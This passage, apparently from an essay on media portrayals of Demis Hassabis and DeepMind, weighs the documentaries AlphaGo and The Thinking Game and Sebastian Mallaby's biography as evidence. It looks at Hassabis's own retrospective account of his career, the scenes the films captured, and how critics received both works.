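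Telling the early history mostly through Hassabis has a similar effect. In the film, a chess tournament in Liechtenstein when he is about 12 makes him doubt that the game deserves his whole life. He told Fortune in 2026 that chess "got me thinking about thinking", and he had told Fridman much the same in 2022. The story depends on his own memory of his childhood, and reporters who repeat it don't add another witness, though repetition makes it feel well established. It may be true, but it is weak evidence that he was already heading towards AGI.

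Hassabis also tends to describe his career as planned when he looks back on it. In the film, he says of going to Cambridge, "I had a plan from the beginning." In December 2025 he told Fry that his "original plan" was to develop AGI carefully in the laboratory while releasing useful offshoots, "exactly what we did with AlphaFold". Later in the conversation he joked that making the ultimate computer games was "maybe always my subconscious plan". He was more candid about chatbots, which he said had turned out to be possible and popular, and he did not claim to have planned for them.

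### Scenes that nobody else recorded

Kohs was selective, but he preserved things that no interview could. Sloan Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* describes the control room in Seoul, where DeepMind's researchers huddle and read out the program's predictions while Lee plays. Reporters covered the match from outside. A researcher could easily remember later that he had been confident, but the film shows how nervous he was that day.

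The meeting about AlphaFold's release is even more useful. The video journalist Cleo Abram asks Hassabis about it in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. In 2021 the team was discussing a service to which scientists would submit a protein and receive its structure. Video Highlight's account of the film suggests that someone then proposed predicting the structure of every known protein in about a month and giving the results to everybody. AlphaFold's free database is now the best example of Hassabis's stated purpose for AI, and the scene shows that its final form came up in a meeting. He had wanted to help scientists for years, but he hadn't planned to do it this way.

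Kohs had been filming at DeepMind for years, so the cameras' presence was less of a coincidence than Hassabis suggested when he told Abram it was funny that they "happened to be" there. People also behave differently when they know they are being filmed, particularly by a crew their employer approved. Still, the disappointment of 2018 would have been hard to stage, because nobody knew how the film would end.

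The most valuable record may be the footage that Kohs didn't use. He filmed through the period after 2016 when Hassabis said little in public about when AGI would come. If Hassabis named a year on camera in 2018, that would be better evidence about the 20-year plan than anything he has said since 2024.

### Reviews and the biography

Critics liked *AlphaGo*. The Los Angeles Times' *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* (2017) calls it lively and compelling, and connects its pace to Kohs's award-winning work on American football films. The review praises it as a sports film, and people watching a sports film want to know who wins and don't expect scrutiny of the team's owner.

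*The Thinking Game* had a more mixed reception. Rotten Tomatoes quotes two British critics who each gave it four stars out of five. One of them, Victoria Luxford of City AM, wrote that it wouldn't allay fears about misuse but did show the intentions behind the technology. The Reviews Hub found it "ultimately a celebratory film" with muted warnings. Film Review Daily also reviewed it favourably, and noted that Kohs raises the possibility of abuse without debating it.

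The harshest review of *The Thinking Game*, from Next Best Picture, gives the film two out of ten. The critic puts it among films that "play like advertisements" and complains that AI's detractors get only a few snippets of airtime. Parts of the review are unfair. For instance, the critic takes Hassabis's remark about "AI-assisted science" in the pandemic as a claim that a chatbot would have helped with vaccines, but AlphaFold isn't a chatbot. However, friendlier critics also noticed how little airtime the detractors get.

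Sebastian Mallaby had similar access for his biography, *The infinity machine* (2026), but wrote as an outsider. He spent thirty-odd hours with Hassabis, probably more than any other writer, but he works for a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, and also spoke to other people. His chapters include "Thiel trouble", "Get Google" and "RaceGPT". According to tianpan.co's piece on the book, also titled *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby asks whether scientific idealism survives a sale to a large company, and covers the scandal over DeepMind's use of NHS patient data and the shock of ChatGPT. Neither summary of the film mentions either episode.

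The easiest way to judge a work's independence is to look for material its subject would probably have preferred to omit, and Mallaby includes some. Hassabis told him in 2023 that "this is wartime", which is hard to reconcile with his later remark that winning is the wrong way to look at AGI. He also explained to Mallaby why he had refused to sign the pause letter. *The Thinking Game* gives viewers little hint of either conversation.

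Reviewers have praised the book. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, calls it engaging. The *Book review* on the blog Digitopoly calls it charming and describes Hassabis as one of the most talented computer scientists of the age, but gets the book's title wrong. Penguin's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) quotes the Financial Times calling it the most insightful portrait of him so far, though publishers select favourable quotes. Penguin's own description is also flattering, saying that Hassabis, unlike his rivals, seeks "not wealth and power but scientific enlightenment".

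Mallaby spent thirty hours with Hassabis, who is charming, and such long access can make an author sympathetic. But Mallaby could compare Hassabis's account of the sale, the patient data and the response to ChatGPT with the accounts of people who had disagreed with him at the time.
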